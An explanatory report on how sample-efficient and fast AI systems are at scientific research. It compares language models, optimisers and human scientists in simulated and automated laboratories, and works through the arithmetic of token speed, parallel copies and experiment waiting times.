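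Models also made poor use of their results. In 235 of the 510 investigations with more than one submission, the final law predicted worse than an earlier one, although this rarely turned a success into a failure. On tasks with uninformative signals, models tried to explain at least one of these signals in 115 of 127 final laws, despite the warning in the instructions. Igoe and colleagues found that every model they tested on their biology tasks, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tended to change its estimates by more than the evidence justified. The worst, an untrained open model answering without reasoning, made changes about eight times too large.

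Unusually, the models in Unsatz could not run their own code. Ordinary data-analysis software might have prevented some of these errors. Starting with a correct law from an earlier task on a related system clearly helped. Agents that had one solved the new task in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) ran a smaller test with stranger laws. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe five invented worlds, each with about five rules that contradict ordinary science. Their system, Albert, divides the work among several copies of a model. One proposes hypotheses, another picks which to test, and a third carries out the experiment. Albert could work for up to 24 hours, and its score came from the best of three runs.

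Running on GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in a world of causal relationships. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. With either model, it found at most three of the five rules in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds. These scores are somewhat generous, because Rowstron and Chadha did not deduct points for false rules. They designed Albert's division of labour partly so that they could use the records to trace where a failure began, but they give no breakdown of the causes of failure in the five worlds.

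In their second test, mixing an alloy from 40 ingredients, the number of experiments depended heavily on how the model searched. Measurements were noisy, and each experiment after the first 15 reduced the score. When the models could write code, Gemini 3.1 ran about 159 experiments on average and GPT-5.4 about 35. Gemini's alloys were better, but it often wrote search programs too large for its computer to finish. GPT-5.4 more often kept its best mixture so far and tried small variations on it. With notes on strategy from its earlier runs, it needed only about 22 experiments.

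### The nearest comparison with human experts

None of these studies tested human scientists. They compare AI systems with each other and with older software, so they don't show whether a chemist would have needed more or fewer experiments than the 60 LLM-AutoSciLab used.

The closest available comparison comes from medicine. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system it announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The AI and a group of physicians worked through simulated patients, asking questions and ordering tests step by step before giving a diagnosis. As in the simulated laboratories, each case had a hidden answer and a price for evidence. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, argue over them and weigh each test's expected value against its cost.

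According to a Korean news report by Park (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the main test of Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO used 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis in 83 per cent of them. Physicians were right in 36 per cent when they could use textbooks and internet searches, and in 22 per cent when they could not. On emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

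The AI's advantage comes partly from knowledge, because reference materials alone improved the physicians' score by more than half. The physicians were also generalists, and Park cites an objection from the technology website TechCrunch that a hospital would normally give such cases to specialists or a team. Some of the journal's cases may also have been in the AI's training data, though that would not so easily explain its lead on the emergency cases.

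The cost figures are harder to interpret. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the AI chose tests with lower estimated costs. Park puts the saving at a half to two-thirds compared with "existing systems", which may mean other AI systems rather than physicians. Cost is a poor measure of the number of tests, since one scan can cost as much as many blood tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) says the study did not establish whether patients would do better.

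The study is good evidence that an AI can outperform trained generalists at gathering evidence and drawing a conclusion from it. But a diagnostician usually chooses among known diseases, while a scientist may have to think of a law that nobody has proposed. In Unsatz, most investigations failed at that step.

### What a simulated laboratory leaves out

Noise is the easiest missing feature to add to these simulations. In LLM-AutoSciLab's main tests, experiments returned exact results. When Kabra and colleagues added small random errors, the system still found the right form of the law, but its coefficients were less accurate. Beyond a certain level of noise, rival laws became indistinguishable and the system's success rate fell abruptly. It recovered complete gene networks much less often even at moderate noise levels. Researchers can reduce random error by repeating an experiment, but halving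 the error takes four times as many runs.

Repeating an experiment does not correct an error that affects every run in the same way, such as a badly calibrated thermometer or a contaminated batch of cells. Kabra and colleagues note that their simulations omit batch effects, failed tests, differences in procedure and treatments that affect the wrong gene. In their gene networks, an attempt to suppress a gene always works. In a real laboratory, a failed attempt can look exactly like evidence that the gene has no effect. Biologists run extra control experiments to tell the two apart, and an AI would have to run them too.

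The designers of a simulation also decide in advance what can be measured. An AI in Unsatz gets a list of signals and a language that can express the true law, and Ji and colleagues discard any task that can't be solved within the budget. Scientists have no such guarantees. For much of the twentieth century, doctors who studied stomach ulcers concentrated on acid and stress. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked most ulcers to a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, that few researchers had thought to look for. More measurements of stomach acid, however well chosen, would not have revealed it.

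## Real laboratories: how many experiments machines and scientists need

Physical experiments cost money and go wrong in ways that simulations leave out, so researchers who automate laboratories have good reason to count them. Some have built self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. A few have also tested the software against scientists.

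### The Robot Scientist

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes an early self-driving laboratory whose task was to work out which enzymes certain yeast genes produce. Yeast makes some of its own amino acids, the building blocks of protein, in a chain of chemical steps, each with its own enzyme. If researchers delete the gene for one enzyme, the chain stops at that step, and the yeast grows only if its food contains a substance the chain normally makes at that step or later. The substances that restore growth therefore show which enzyme is missing.

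The software began with a detailed model of the chain. It listed the possible enzymes for each deleted gene and chose an experiment that should narrow the list at low cost. A robot ran the experiment, and the software crossed out the enzymes that the result ruled out, then chose another experiment. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes a test with eight yeast strains and nine substances, which the robot could add singly or in pairs, making 360 possible experiments. A round covered one experiment on each of four strains and took 48 hours, including about six hours of preparation and at least 24 of growth. Running all 360 experiments would have taken more than 180 days. Simulations suggested that five rounds, or ten days, would be enough for most strains, so the researchers set that as the limit.

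King and colleagues found the software's choices "competitive with human performance". Those choices also cost a third as much as always picking the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as picking at random. The hundredfold saving in money doesn't mean the software needed a hundred times fewer experiments, because the most expensive of the nine substances cost over 900 times as much as the cheapest. If a pair of substances costs the sum of their prices, a random chooser could cut its average cost nearly eightfold just by avoiding the most expensive one.

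The researchers already knew what the genes did, so they could check the answers. For five of the eight genes, even perfect reasoning could only have narrowed the answer to two to four enzymes, because the substances needed to narrow it further were unavailable.

### Fifty chemists against an optimiser

Most self-driving laboratories now use Bayesian optimisation, which resembles the Bayesian experiment design of the simulated laboratories but looks for the best result rather than the most informative experiment. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict the outcome of every untried experiment, with a margin of uncertainty. The software then picks the experiment with the largest expected improvement on the best existing result.

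Suppose the best yield so far is 80 per cent. Experiment A will almost certainly give 82, so its expected improvement is 2 points. Experiment B is equally likely to give 60 or 96. Its average is only 78, but half the time it improves the record by 16 points, so its expected improvement is 8 points and the software runs B.

Shields, Stevens and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*, tested this method against 50 chemists and engineers from the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb and several universities in a game. The players had to find the best yield for a palladium-catalysed reaction by choosing the base, the solvent, the concentration, the temperature and the ligand, a molecule that attaches to the palladium and changes how it behaves. They could run five experiments at a time, up to 100 in total, or about 6 per cent of the possible combinations.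 The game then showed them the yields from reactions the researchers had already run in the laboratory.

People did better in the first batch, when the software was choosing at random. After the fifth batch, or 25 experiments, the software's average best yield was significantly higher than theirs. The software usually found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and every run found them by the end. Only 28 of the 50 people came within 1 per cent of the best yield. Shields and colleagues concluded that the software was more efficient on average and more consistent.

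Many players stopped early, often because they thought they had already found the best conditions. The researchers recalculated the comparison as if every player who stopped had reached a perfect yield in the next batch. On that generous assumption, people and software did equally well on average. The true gap is probably larger, since a chemist who wrongly believes the work is finished would also stop in a real laboratory.

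The players' experience may have held them back later in the game. All three of the best combinations used an unusual ligand, and Shields and colleagues suggest that experts may have preferred ligands they knew from similar reactions.

The researchers' claim that the software started with no knowledge is true only of the particular reaction. They had tuned it on published results from related palladium reactions and described each ingredient with properties calculated from quantum mechanics, which gave it a useful prior about which chemicals were likely to behave alike. Adding the players' opening choices helped at first but made little lasting difference.

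### Mapping where crystals form

In *Human versus Robots in the Discovery and Crystallization of Gigantic Polyoxometalates* (2017), Duros, Grizou and colleagues ran a smaller contest with a different goal, to find which mixtures of ingredients would produce crystals of a new ring-shaped compound of molybdenum and cerium. Two doctoral students, an algorithm and a random chooser started with the same 89 results. Each then had ten rounds of ten experiments, carried out by a robot, with an overnight wait for crystals in every round. The algorithm and the random chooser had two runs each.

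The researchers then trained a separate program on the data from each method and measured how well it predicted whether a mixture would crystallise. Trained on only the 89 starting results, it was right 68.1 per cent of the time.

| Who chose the experiments | Crystals in 100 experiments, by run | Prediction accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 27 and 32 | 82.4 per cent |
| Doctoral students | 26 and 47 | 77.1 per cent |
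| Random choice | 4 and 2 | 68.7 per cent |

One student found far more crystals than anyone else by taking small steps away from mixtures that already worked. This works well for making crystals but poorly for predicting which mixtures will form them. The algorithm jumped to mixtures where it predicted crystals would stop forming, and the region it mapped was about six times as large as the students'.

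*Return on Experiment* (2026) makes a related criticism of how researchers assess self-driving laboratories. The usual measures give no credit for an experiment that reduces uncertainty without improving the best result, such as a failed mixture that shows where crystals stop forming. The paper proposes dividing the information gained by the total cost, including computing.

In a second study, *Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition* (Duros, Grizou and colleagues, 2019), the algorithm suggested 20 experiments in each round and a chemist chose ten of them. The starting accuracy in this study was 66.5 per cent. Three such teams reached an average accuracy of 75.6 per cent, compared with 71.8 for the algorithm alone and 66.3 for people alone.

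The scores for people and the algorithm alone seem to come from the 2017 runs, tested on a larger set of 989 mixtures. If so, the students' experiments improved predictions by nine points on the first test and not at all on the second. The algorithm led on both, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the test. Two students are also too few to represent chemists in general.

### The acceleration factor

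Researchers usually summarise such comparisons with the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference strategy needs to reach a target, divided by the number the tested strategy needs. Suppose random choice needs 60 experiments to reach a yield of 90 per cent, a chemist needs 15 and an optimiser needs 10. The optimiser's acceleration factor is 60/10 = 6 against random choice, but only 15/10 = 1.5 against the chemist.

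*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 33 published acceleration factors, which ranged from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6. The paper found that the factor tends to rise with the number of variables, but grouping its figures shows that the rise is uneven.

| Number of variables | Results | Median acceleration factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 2.5 | 1.3 to 25 |
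| 4 | 13 | 10 | 1.4 to 100 |
| 5 to 10 | 13 | 7.4 | 2 to 61 |

We should expect some increase, because random search gets much worse as variables are added. If a good result requires every variable to be in the right fifth of its range, a random experiment succeeds one time in 5 with one variable and one time in 625 with four. Both an optimiser and a chemist can learn from failures and move towards the right region. A high factor for a problem with many variables may therefore reflect the weakness of random search more than any advantage over people.

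Random sampling is by far the most common reference strategy, and only two of the 33 results involve a person. In one, experts took 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis and an optimiser took ten, a factor of 1.3. The other, on battery electrolytes, lists random search as 1.3 times as fast as a human. An optimiser was six times as fast as random search on the same problem, so it would have been about eight times as fast as the human if all three had the same target. One comparison ran on a computer model and the other on past data, so neither used new physical experiments. The list leaves out the game with 50 chemists, where many players never reached the best yield and a single factor would be hard to define.

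Only seven of the 33 results come from new physical experiments. Most of the others, including the factor of 100, come from replaying past data. In that case, an optimiser matched 10,000 random samples with 100 of its own. Adesiji and colleagues add that researchers often don't count the experiments they ran beforehand to decide which ranges to search. In their simulations, the factor also kept rising as the target approached the best possible result, so a laboratory can report a higher figure by setting a harder goal.

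### Language models choose the experiments

A language model can suggest new ingredients and use what it has read, whereas an ordinary optimiser needs people to tell it what to vary. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked GPT-5 (released by OpenAI in August 2025) to reduce the cost of making a fluorescent protein without living cells. The process mixes DNA with lysate (the contents of broken-up bacteria) and a range of other chemicals. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks made them and measured the protein.

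In six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures, including about 29,500 in six main rounds. A reaction usually ran for 20 hours, but a round took a month on average, including the time to process dozens of plates and change the set-up between rounds. The best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the published record of $698.

GPT-5 was responsible for only part of the saving. Costs fell sharply in the fourth round, after the researchers had given the model internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper with the record recipe. By then they had also improved the lysate and switched to a different DNA design. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) emphasises that the model needed only three rounds to set the record once it had the tools and papers, but those rounds also used the improved lysate and new DNA design.

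A litre of the best recipe's mixture cost about 23 per cent less than before and produced 27 per cent more protein. Lysate and DNA had made up over 90 per cent of the old cost, and the new recipe used a sixth less lysate and about 40 per cent less DNA. These lower amounts were the laboratory's standard for every reaction, so GPT-5 apparently did not choose them. It chose the other ingredients, which helped the mixture produce more protein from less lysate. GPT-5 had suggested several of the ingredients that made the record recipe cheap, including ribose and potassium phosphate, before it saw that recipe.

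People also wrote the robots' instructions, bought the extra chemicals that GPT-5 asked for, adjusted solutions that were hard to dispense and loaded the machines. Smith and colleagues found that GPT-5 had made fundamental design errors in only two of 480 plates. But they compared its recipe with a published figure, not with the work of a chemist or an ordinary optimiser using the same laboratory. The project shows what a language model can achieve with tens of thousands of experiments, but not how few it needs.

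Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, used far fewer experiments. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave it only the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin's language models reviewed 151 papers, compared ten possible causes and proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste. After reviewing about 400 more papers, they listed 30 drug candidates. People tested the top five, and one, Y-27632, made the cells take up more material. Robin suggested measuring how this drug changed gene activity in the cells, and proposed a second set of drugs. People tested ten of those, and the best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that acts on the same enzyme as Y-27632.

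Fifteen candidates is a small number for a drug search, but it is hard to tell how many experiments Robin saved. One of the papers it found had already reported that Y-27632 has this effect on eye cells from human donors. A specialist who knew that paper might also have gone straight to drugs of this type.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. According to Robin's analysis, ripasudil increased the cells' uptake 7.5-fold, but a human analysis put the increase at 1.75-fold. Analysts of this kind of data have to decide which cells to count, and Robin's results could vary between runs on the same data. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Robin's analysis depends heavily on instructions from experts. People did all the laboratory work, and they fed the cells beads that were easier to get than the material Robin had proposed. The tests used cultured cells, so they don't show whether ripasudil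 would help patients.

### More experiments and more discoveries

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, mixes powders, bakes them and uses X-rays to see what has formed, with AI choosing the next attempt. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026) puts its pace at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher. In 2023, the lab's team reported in *Nature* that they had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers then questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, which running more experiments at the same speed would not have settled. The journal article was later corrected.

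Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* that a laboratory's output can rise without its evidence improving. They want researchers to report attempted experiments, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. If a laboratory doubled its experiments from 1,000 to 2,000 a month but still confirmed only five claims a month, each confirmed claim would take 400 experiments instead of 200.

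Drug companies have the same problem on a larger scale. One of them, Recursion, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week on cells, and several of its drug candidates have reached clinical trials. But Scientific American describes the benefit of this approach as unproven for most of the industry.

### Known variables and new questions

In the contests between people and algorithms, the researchers decided what could vary and what counted as success before the search began. The optimiser in the game with 50 chemists found the unusual ligand because the researchers had put it on the list, and it could not have added a ligand itself.

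Language models have more freedom. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 extra ingredients, and several of them were in the best recipes. Robin chose which biological process to target and how to test it. But people had still chosen the goals, which were cheaper protein for GPT-5 and a treatment for blindness for Robin. People also set the direction of research at the A-Lab.

An acceleration factor can't measure the ability to ask new questions, because it needs a target set in advance. Andrew Beam, the chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are "intelligence-limited" and do not depend on the number of experiments. His company builds AI for scientific reasoning, so he has an interest in making this claim, but it fits the failures in Unsatz, where models lacked the right hypothesis more often than the right data.

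Automated searches sometimes find new compounds. The ring-shaped compound in the crystal contest first appeared in a robot's experiments, and Duros and colleagues later made it by hand. The discovery was modest, since chemists already knew a compound with the same structure but with praseodymium in place of cerium.

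## How fast AI thinks, and what many copies working around the clock add

A computer chip ticks about a billion times a second, while even a fast neuron fires only about a hundred times. From this ten-million-fold difference, people often conclude that AI thinks millions of times faster than a person. Yudkowsky and Soares make a more careful version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They allow 1,000 transistor operations for the work of one neural spike, which still makes the machine 10,000 times faster.

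Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who corrected the Chinchilla estimates, rejected the comparison in early 2024 in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. A typical language model of the time had about 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications, the large batches of arithmetic that do most of the model's work. These have to run in sequence, because each uses the result of the one before. Nvidia's A100 chip ticked 1.41 billion times a second, but even its smallest matrix multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds, since fetching data and starting each job take time. A multiplication big enough to use the chip efficiently took about 100 microseconds. One token therefore needed at least

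200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds,

which allows 50 tokens a second. The chip's clock ticks about 28 million times in those 20 milliseconds, while a neuron that fires a hundred times a second fires twice. Despite its far faster clock, the chip therefore produces only one token for every two firings of the neuron.

Erdil's figure of 50 was the limit when the chip is used efficiently. If engineers could split every multiplication into pieces that finished in 4.5 microseconds, the same 200 steps would take 0.9 milliseconds, allowing about 1,100 tokens a second. His objection to the clock-speed argument still holds at that rate, because clock speed measures how fast the chip takes one tiny step, and nobody knows how many such steps a human-quality thought requires.

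### Tokens per second in late 2026

Ordinary AI chips are still not much faster than Erdil's estimate. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, expect Nvidia's Blackwell chips to give each user about 100 tokens a second when a reasonable number of users share them, and 200 at most. Measured speeds are consistent with this. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured 103 tokens a second for Anthropic's strongest public model (*Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*) and 71 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra (Max) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석*).

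Customers can pay double the price per token for Claude Fable 5.2's fast mode, which runs up to 2.5 times as fast (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). Standard speeds are also rising. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the new models produce tokens up to 30 per cent faster than version 5.1.

Larger gains come from chips with a different design. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, explains that a model writes one token at a time and the chip must reread the model's data from memory for each one, so memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed. Talpade's employer, Cerebras, makes chips the size of a dinner plate that hold the data beside the processors. Talpade says their memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, is 5,400 times that of a typical Nvidia GB300.

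In August 2026 OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol on these chips to selected customers. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a top speed of 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed. That implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second, very close to Erdil's figure. Cerebras quotes a measurement of 981 tokens a second on Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters.

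Xie and colleagues estimate that the next system, the CS-4, will reach nearly 4,000 tokens a second on leading models, compared with 2,000 for the CS-3. The speeds reported for Sol and Kimi are less than half the CS-3 estimate. The CS-4 uses the same silicon as the CS-3 at twice the clock speed, with almost twice the power. Clock speed is therefore a good guide to relative speed when two machines are otherwise the same, but a chip and a brain are very different in other ways.

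### How fast people think

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives rates of 120 words a minute for an advanced typist and 160 for a talk at a comfortable pace. People read silently at roughly 250 words a minute. The comparison with AI speeds below assumes four tokens for every three words.

| | Tokens per second | Compared with speech |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 2.7 | 0.75 times |
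| Speech | 3.6 | 1 |
| Silent reading | 5.6 | 1.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest reasoning setting | 71 | 20 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest reasoning setting | 103 | 29 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 210 times |
| Leading models on the CS-4 (estimate) | nearly 4,000 | 1,100 times |

People don't think only in words, so Zheng and Meister looked for a measure that also covers other activities. They conclude that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A typist who produces two words a second, at five characters a word and about one bit a character, conveys 10 bits a second. A champion who memorises a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded takes in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. A card-memory champion took in 18 bits a second. The eyes and other senses collect at least a billion bits a second.

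The 10-bit figure measures how quickly people choose between distinguishable actions or take in facts they can later reproduce. It doesn't measure the work the brain does to make a choice. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 32 moves has produced five bits, less than a hundredth of a bit per second, however much analysis the move required. Zheng and Meister extend the limit to pure thought using the game Twenty Questions, where a player thinks of one of about a million things in a few seconds. Their argument is weak because they count the possible answers and ignore the thinking that led to one of them.

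Neith writes in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that the two researchers reviewed earlier studies and records rather than running new experiments. Meister told her that the activities mostly involve conscious processing, and that he has seen no evidence of faster unconscious processing.

At four bits per token, Fable 5.2 produces about 400 bits a second, or 40 times the human rate. The true ratio is probably lower, because much of what a reasoning model writes is easy to predict from what it has just written.

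### From tokens to finished work

A model that produces tokens faster can still take longer to finish a job. Fable 5.2 produces tokens 45 per cent faster than Astra, but it needs 44.1 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis's set of nine tests, which cover programming, office work, physics and other areas. Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives 19.2 minutes for Astra. Fable produced 275 million tokens over the whole set, compared with 54 million for Astra. Fable also scored higher, 65 against 57, so the extra text may have been useful.

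At 103 tokens a second, a model can write about 200,000 words in 44 minutes, which would take a person 21 hours to say aloud. No expert uses that many words to solve a problem that takes an afternoon. Models spell out steps that a person would skip, try approaches that fail, and check the same result several times. Branwen calls these monologues highly wasteful in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*.

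Timings of people and models on the same task are rare, and people are faster in some of them. Many models took far longer than people on the games in *AI GameStore*, although they could produce text much faster than anyone can speak. According to a reply under Erdil's post, chess programs on home computers in 1997 could play as well as the best people, but only with orders of magnitude more time to think. On a task in Artificial Analysis's tests, Fable's 44 minutes is 11 times faster than an expert who would need an eight-hour day, but only 1.4 times faster than one who would need an hour.

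These times are also changing quickly. OpenAI estimates that Astra needs about 40 minutes for a typical task in OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI can operate a computer, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra succeeds more often.

Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* calculates time per task by dividing the number of tokens a model writes by its output speed, so the figure excludes time spent waiting for programs to run. Those waits limit the benefit of faster output. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of computer experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. The company expects Ultrafast to let them complete several rounds in a working day, a useful gain but probably well short of 14-fold.

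### Working without rest

An AI can work all 168 hours of the week. Against a 40-hour working week, that is a factor of

168/40 = 4.2.

An AI that never stops works 2.8 times as many hours as a scientist who works 60 hours a week, and 4.8 times as many as one who works 40 hours a week and takes six weeks off a year. This ratio multiplies any advantage in speed, so an AI that also finishes each task in a tenth of the time would do 42 times as much in a week as a person working 40 hours. Working around the clock also shortens some delays. If a measurement finishes at five on Friday afternoon, a researcher who returns at nine on Monday loses 64 hours.

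Human laboratories could also work around the clock, as hospitals and power stations do, by hiring about four people for each post. But the shifts would have to explain their work to each other, and some of the reasons behind a decision would get lost. An AI that keeps a full record of its reasoning has less of this problem, although the ARC-AGI-3 results showed that a model performs much worse when the software around it discards that record.

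### Why copies are not the same as speed

Running more copies is much easier than making one copy faster. During Erdil's 20 milliseconds, a chip can work on tokens for many separate requests, and AI companies have put thousands of copies to work on a single problem. But copies may duplicate each other's work, and some steps can't begin until others have finished. A simple model of research output is

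output = s × N^λ,

where N is the number of workers, s is the speed of each, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how well the work divides. If λ is 0.5, 100 copies at normal speed produce 100^0.5 = 10 times as much as one worker. A single mind 100 times faster produces 100 times as much. Matching it with copies would take 10,000 of them.

The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. Checking 1,000 papers for errors divides almost perfectly, so λ would be close to 1, while a proof in which every line depends on the last has a λ close to 0. The formula also assumes that more copies always help. Computer engineers use a stricter rule, Amdahl's law, for work with a part that cannot be divided. If that part is a tenth of the job, N copies speed up the whole by a factor of

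1/(0.1 + 0.9/N).

With 100 copies, the factor is 9.2, close to the other model's answer. With 10,000, it is still just under 10, while the other model gives 100. Predictions about what a very large number of copies could do therefore depend on whether research contains steps that must happen in order, and how large a share of it they make up.

Copies can also attempt the same problem separately. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 40 per cent chance of at least one success, and 100 have a 99.4 per cent chance. Someone still has to recognise the right answer, which is easy if it is a computer program with tests but hard if it is a theory about a disease. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Branwen points out that this ruins the gains from picking the best of many attempts, and suggests using reinforcement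 learning to make the attempts more varied.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published results showing gains from both longer reasoning and more attempts. During reinforcement learning, its model R1-Zero came to reason at much greater length, and its score on a mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Longer reasoning can't account for all of that gain, because the training also improved the model in other ways. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 86.7 per cent. This cut the errors by slightly more than half and took 64 times the computation.

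More thinking time also has diminishing returns. Artificial Analysis gives Astra a score of 55 at its second-highest reasoning setting, which takes 9.4 minutes per task, and 57 at its highest, which takes about twice as long (19.2 minutes). A mind 100 times faster would finish 100 times as many problems of the kind it can already solve, but it would not necessarily solve problems 100 times harder, or even many that a slower mind could not solve given more time.

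### What more speed would cost

At Fable 5.2's prices, speed looks like a better purchase than extra copies, at least for small gains. Fast mode provides up to 2.5 times the speed at double the price per token. With λ at 0.5, getting 2.5 times the output by running more copies would take 6.25 copies and cost 6.25 times as much. Customers already using the fastest mode available can only increase output further by adding copies.

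Very fast service is expensive to set up. Each Cerebras wafer holds only 44 gigabytes, so a large model needs many of them. Xie and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and a context of a million tokens, would need at least about 20 wafer systems, or about 40 to handle 256 requests at once. They put the upfront investment at over $20 million. They also expect customers such as OpenAI to save memory by offering Sol with a shorter context on these systems, which would matter to a researcher who wants a model to consider months of results at once.

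Developers can also get faster output by using a smaller model. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* describes a smaller programming model that writes over 1,000 tokens a second. The fastest model in Artificial Analysis's comparison, GPT-6 Luna at its low setting, takes 0.6 minutes per task.

Branwen argues that far greater speeds are possible. In one test he cites, a 70-billion-parameter model running on Cerebras chips at 1,500 tokens a second completed a programming task in 1.5 seconds. Designers could invent programming languages that need fewer tokens, train models to skip most of their written reasoning, remove the parts of a network that contribute least, and build the finished model permanently into a chip. With all these changes, he would not be surprised if the task took 10 milliseconds, which is 150 times faster. He compares this to virtual-reality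 headsets, which already draw a new scene about every 10 milliseconds on cheap hardware.

The estimate is speculative and covers only one short task. Some of the speedup comes from shrinking the model, which usually lowers quality. Branwen accepts that speed, precision and intelligence trade off against one another, and that at the extremes a slightly smarter controller can make up for being much slower. He also doubts that anyone would need a complicated program within milliseconds.

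An engineer who works on AI chips went further in the discussion under Erdil's post. He calculated that a model with 175 billion parameters could run about a million times faster than the brain if every parameter had its own multiplier. This would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one Nvidia H100. Erdil replied that a network the size of the brain, built this way on a single chip, would cover about two square kilometres. Light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second, so the chip's clock could run at most 300 times as fast as the engineer's own figure for the brain. The engineer answered that designers would spread the work over thousands of linked chips, each starting on the next input as soon as it had passed on the last. That arrangement lets a machine work on many lines of thought at once, but it speeds up a single line much less, because each token has to pass through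 the whole network before the next can start.

Amodei assumes that powerful AI will work at 10 to 100 times human speed, and reaching those speeds doesn't require such a machine. Ordinary AI services already produce tokens at 20 to 30 times the pace of speech, though their speed advantage in finished work is smaller and varies by task.

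## The arithmetic of waiting: what faster thinking gains when experiments take fixed time

An AI that writes 20 times as fast as a person speaks still has to wait a week for cells that take a week to grow. The value of its speed depends on how a project's time divides between thinking and waiting. Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from running more copies, limits the gain from faster thinking in the same way. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl set out the argument in 1967. If a share p of a job runs s times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

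1/((1 − p) + p/s).

However large s becomes, the factor can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

Suppose a research project takes 20 rounds, each with 10 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting. A human team needs 20 × (10 + 20) = 600 days. Thinking takes a third of that time (p = 1/3), so the greatest possible speedup is 1.5.

| Change | Days |
|---|---|
| Human team | 600 |
| Thinking 10 times faster | 420 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 402 |
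| Instant thinking | 400 |
| Human speed, half the rounds | 300 |
| Thinking 100 times faster, half the rounds | 201 |
| Thinking 100 times faster, a sixth of the rounds | 67 |

Most of the benefit of speed comes from the first tenfold increase. A team that thinks at human speed but needs half the rounds would finish 102 days before an AI that thinks 100 times faster but needs all 20. The median acceleration factor in published tests of self-driving laboratories is six, but a sixfold cut in rounds may be too much to hope for, because most of those tests counted experiments rather than rounds and compared the laboratories with choosing experiments at random.

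Faster thinking increases the number of projects an AI can handle much more than it shortens each one. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, contrasts Amdahl's law with the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that people often use extra processors to do more work in the same time. In the example, one scientist could run three projects in rotation, thinking about one while the other two wait. An AI that thinks 100 times faster could run 201, given enough laboratories. It would finish about 201 projects in 402 days, compared with the scientist's three in 600 days, which is 100 times as many per day. But a patient who needs one particular drug would still wait two-thirds as long as before.

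### How many extra rounds a fast thinker can afford

The same arithmetic shows how much sample efficiency an AI can lack and still finish first. Let t be the thinking time and w the waiting time in each round, and suppose people need n rounds. They finish in n(t + w). An AI that thinks s times faster but needs r times as many rounds finishes in rn(t/s + w). It wins only if

r < (t + w)/(t/s + w).

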